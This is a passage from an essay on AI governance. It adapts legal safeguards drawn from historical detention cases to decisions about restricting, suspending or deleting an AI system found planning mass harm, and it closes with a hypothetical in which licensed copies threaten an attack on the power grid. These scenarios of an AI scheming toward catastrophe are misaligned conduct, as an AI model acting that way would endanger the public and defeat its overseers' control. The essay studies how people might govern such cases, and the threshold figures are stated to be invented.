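These conditions would have ruled out the worst cases in the historical record. The removal of Japanese Americans in 1942 fails nearly all of the conditions, and redress took 46 years. The Belmarsh detentions had a tribunal and a renewal date, but they fail the third condition because the government could not explain why house arrest with an electronic tag was not enough. The Landau rules limited interrogators to moderate force but let the agency decide in secret what counted as moderate.

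The Landau case also shows the list's main weakness. The first four conditions call for judgement, and an agency judging its own case can always find that it has met them, so they protect the system only if the fifth condition works.

It is not obvious who should decide. The company understands the system best, but it may want to save a profitable product or get rid of an embarrassing one. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay the independent evaluator of its models, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audits at the lowest price. A judge is more independent but knows less about AI. A judge advised by licensed evaluators whom the developer neither chose nor paid would probably be best.

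Somebody should also argue the system's side. The company and the government may both want to get rid of it, and then neither would have a reason to suggest that the plan was fiction. In Britain, security-cleared lawyers represent the interests of terrorism suspects who are not allowed to see the secret evidence against them, and a legislature could provide similar representation for an AI system. This would be useful even if the system were not a moral patient, because misreading the plan would also harm the system's users.

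Expiry dates would have to work differently for AI systems than for detained people. When a detention order lapses, the prisoner goes free, but restoring a dangerous system's network access because somebody missed a deadline would be reckless. Expiry could instead lift the suspension but keep the restrictions, so that the system ran again in a sealed environment under close watch. Renewals could also become harder to obtain over time, as in Ackerman's scheme for emergency powers.

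### Applying the conditions to the system with a plan

The company in the example found that its system had spent several days on a detailed plan to cause mass harm the following month, but had not begun to carry it out. The company would need little justification to read more of the system's output and take away some of its tools. Similarly, a laboratory may take a key from a worker who has written about releasing a virus, without asking a judge first. The full list of conditions should apply only to suspension and more severe measures.

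To meet the first condition, the company reruns the system in a sealed environment. Say 40 out of 100 copies take the next step in the plan, and experts think an attempt by the unrestricted system would have a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance of catastrophe is 40% × 5%, or one in 50. Taking away the system's tools and network access cuts its chance of success to 0.1%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to one in 2,500. Each measure is judged by the danger that remains after the milder ones. The minimums in this table are invented, like the other figures, but they rise with the severity of the measure.

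| What the company has already done | Chance of catastrophe left | Next measure | Minimum chance that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 50 | Restriction | 1 in 100,000 |
| Restricted the system | 1 in 2,500 | Suspension | 1 in 10,000 |
| Suspended it and secured the weights | 1 in a million | Deletion | 1 in 100 |

On these figures, the company may suspend the system but may not delete it. The remaining danger is that someone steals the weights and restarts the system, and the company can reduce that risk by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several people. An official who counted only expected deaths would still want to delete the system if the plan was to kill everyone. The minimum prevents that reasoning from justifying every deletion.

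Suspension is also easier to justify because the company can still delete the system later, or restart it if the plan turns out to be a story that a user asked for. It preserves the best evidence of whether the company was right, and storage is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as it exists.

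Keeping the weights may not be enough, however. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the copy that spent several days on this plan is distinguished only by its notes and the record of its work. If the company kept only the weights, it could later start a system with the same character but no memory of what had happened. It is hard to say whether that system would be the same individual, and the company can avoid the question by saving everything.

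A company could also misuse suspension to avoid the stricter test for deletion. It could suspend a system and never restart it, which would leave the system hardly better off than if it had been deleted. The renewal requirement is meant to prevent this, but it would not always succeed, because the company might go bankrupt or a frightened judge might renew the order every time.

A company that keeps the old weights can reverse retraining, but switching back may wrong the retrained system if that system is a moral patient. Retraining should therefore come after suspension, and only if the company has good evidence that it would change what the system does as well as what it writes.

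The first condition raises a moral problem. Testing whether the system means its plan involves creating 100 copies, deceiving each one about its situation and then stopping it. If the system is a moral patient, that looks much like what Emma's makers did to her, and the company might wrong 100 minds to be fair to one. The company could use fewer and shorter runs, and store the copies instead of deleting them. It could also skip the tests and leave the system suspended for longer, which might be kinder if a suspended system feels nothing. But giving more weight to the system's interests makes it harder for the company to gather the evidence that would clear the system.

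If the plan was never serious, the company should restart the system where it stopped, tell it what happened and return it to its work, which is possible only if the company hasn't deleted it. The company should also compensate customers who lost money because of the suspension.

### When there is no time

These procedures take days, but the company may sometimes have only minutes. If staff find that the plan is due to start in 15 minutes, they cannot run 100 tests or wait for a judge.

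In most such cases, they can suspend the system immediately and have an independent judge consider the evidence within two or three days. A mistake would then cause a short interruption, though this could be serious if a hospital depends on the system. The House bill has a useful provision for this, which directs the secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to move important operations to a backup or an earlier version.

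This emergency rule is easy to abuse, since anyone who wants to avoid a judge can say there was no time. But it does less damage if it covers only reversible measures, and if those measures lapse unless a judge confirms them. A company that used the rule every week would also leave a record that reviewers could question.

The conditions fail when no reversible measure would work and nobody has time to decide properly. Escaping is itself an act, so the authorities usually don't need an exception for intentions to deal with an escaped system. A harder case is a model licensed to hundreds of firms that run it on their own machines. One copy writes that all the copies will attack the power grid in an hour. None has acted yet, and the developer cannot switch off the others. The only quick measure is to disconnect several data centres, which could kill hospital patients and might fail anyway because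 backup generators could keep the data centres running.

An official in that position cannot test the evidence, reliably quantify the danger or find a milder step, and if she is wrong, nobody can give the dead patients redress. The developer could have helped her much earlier by keeping a working means of suspending every copy as a condition of licensing the model. Writing the exception's conditions more carefully would not help her.
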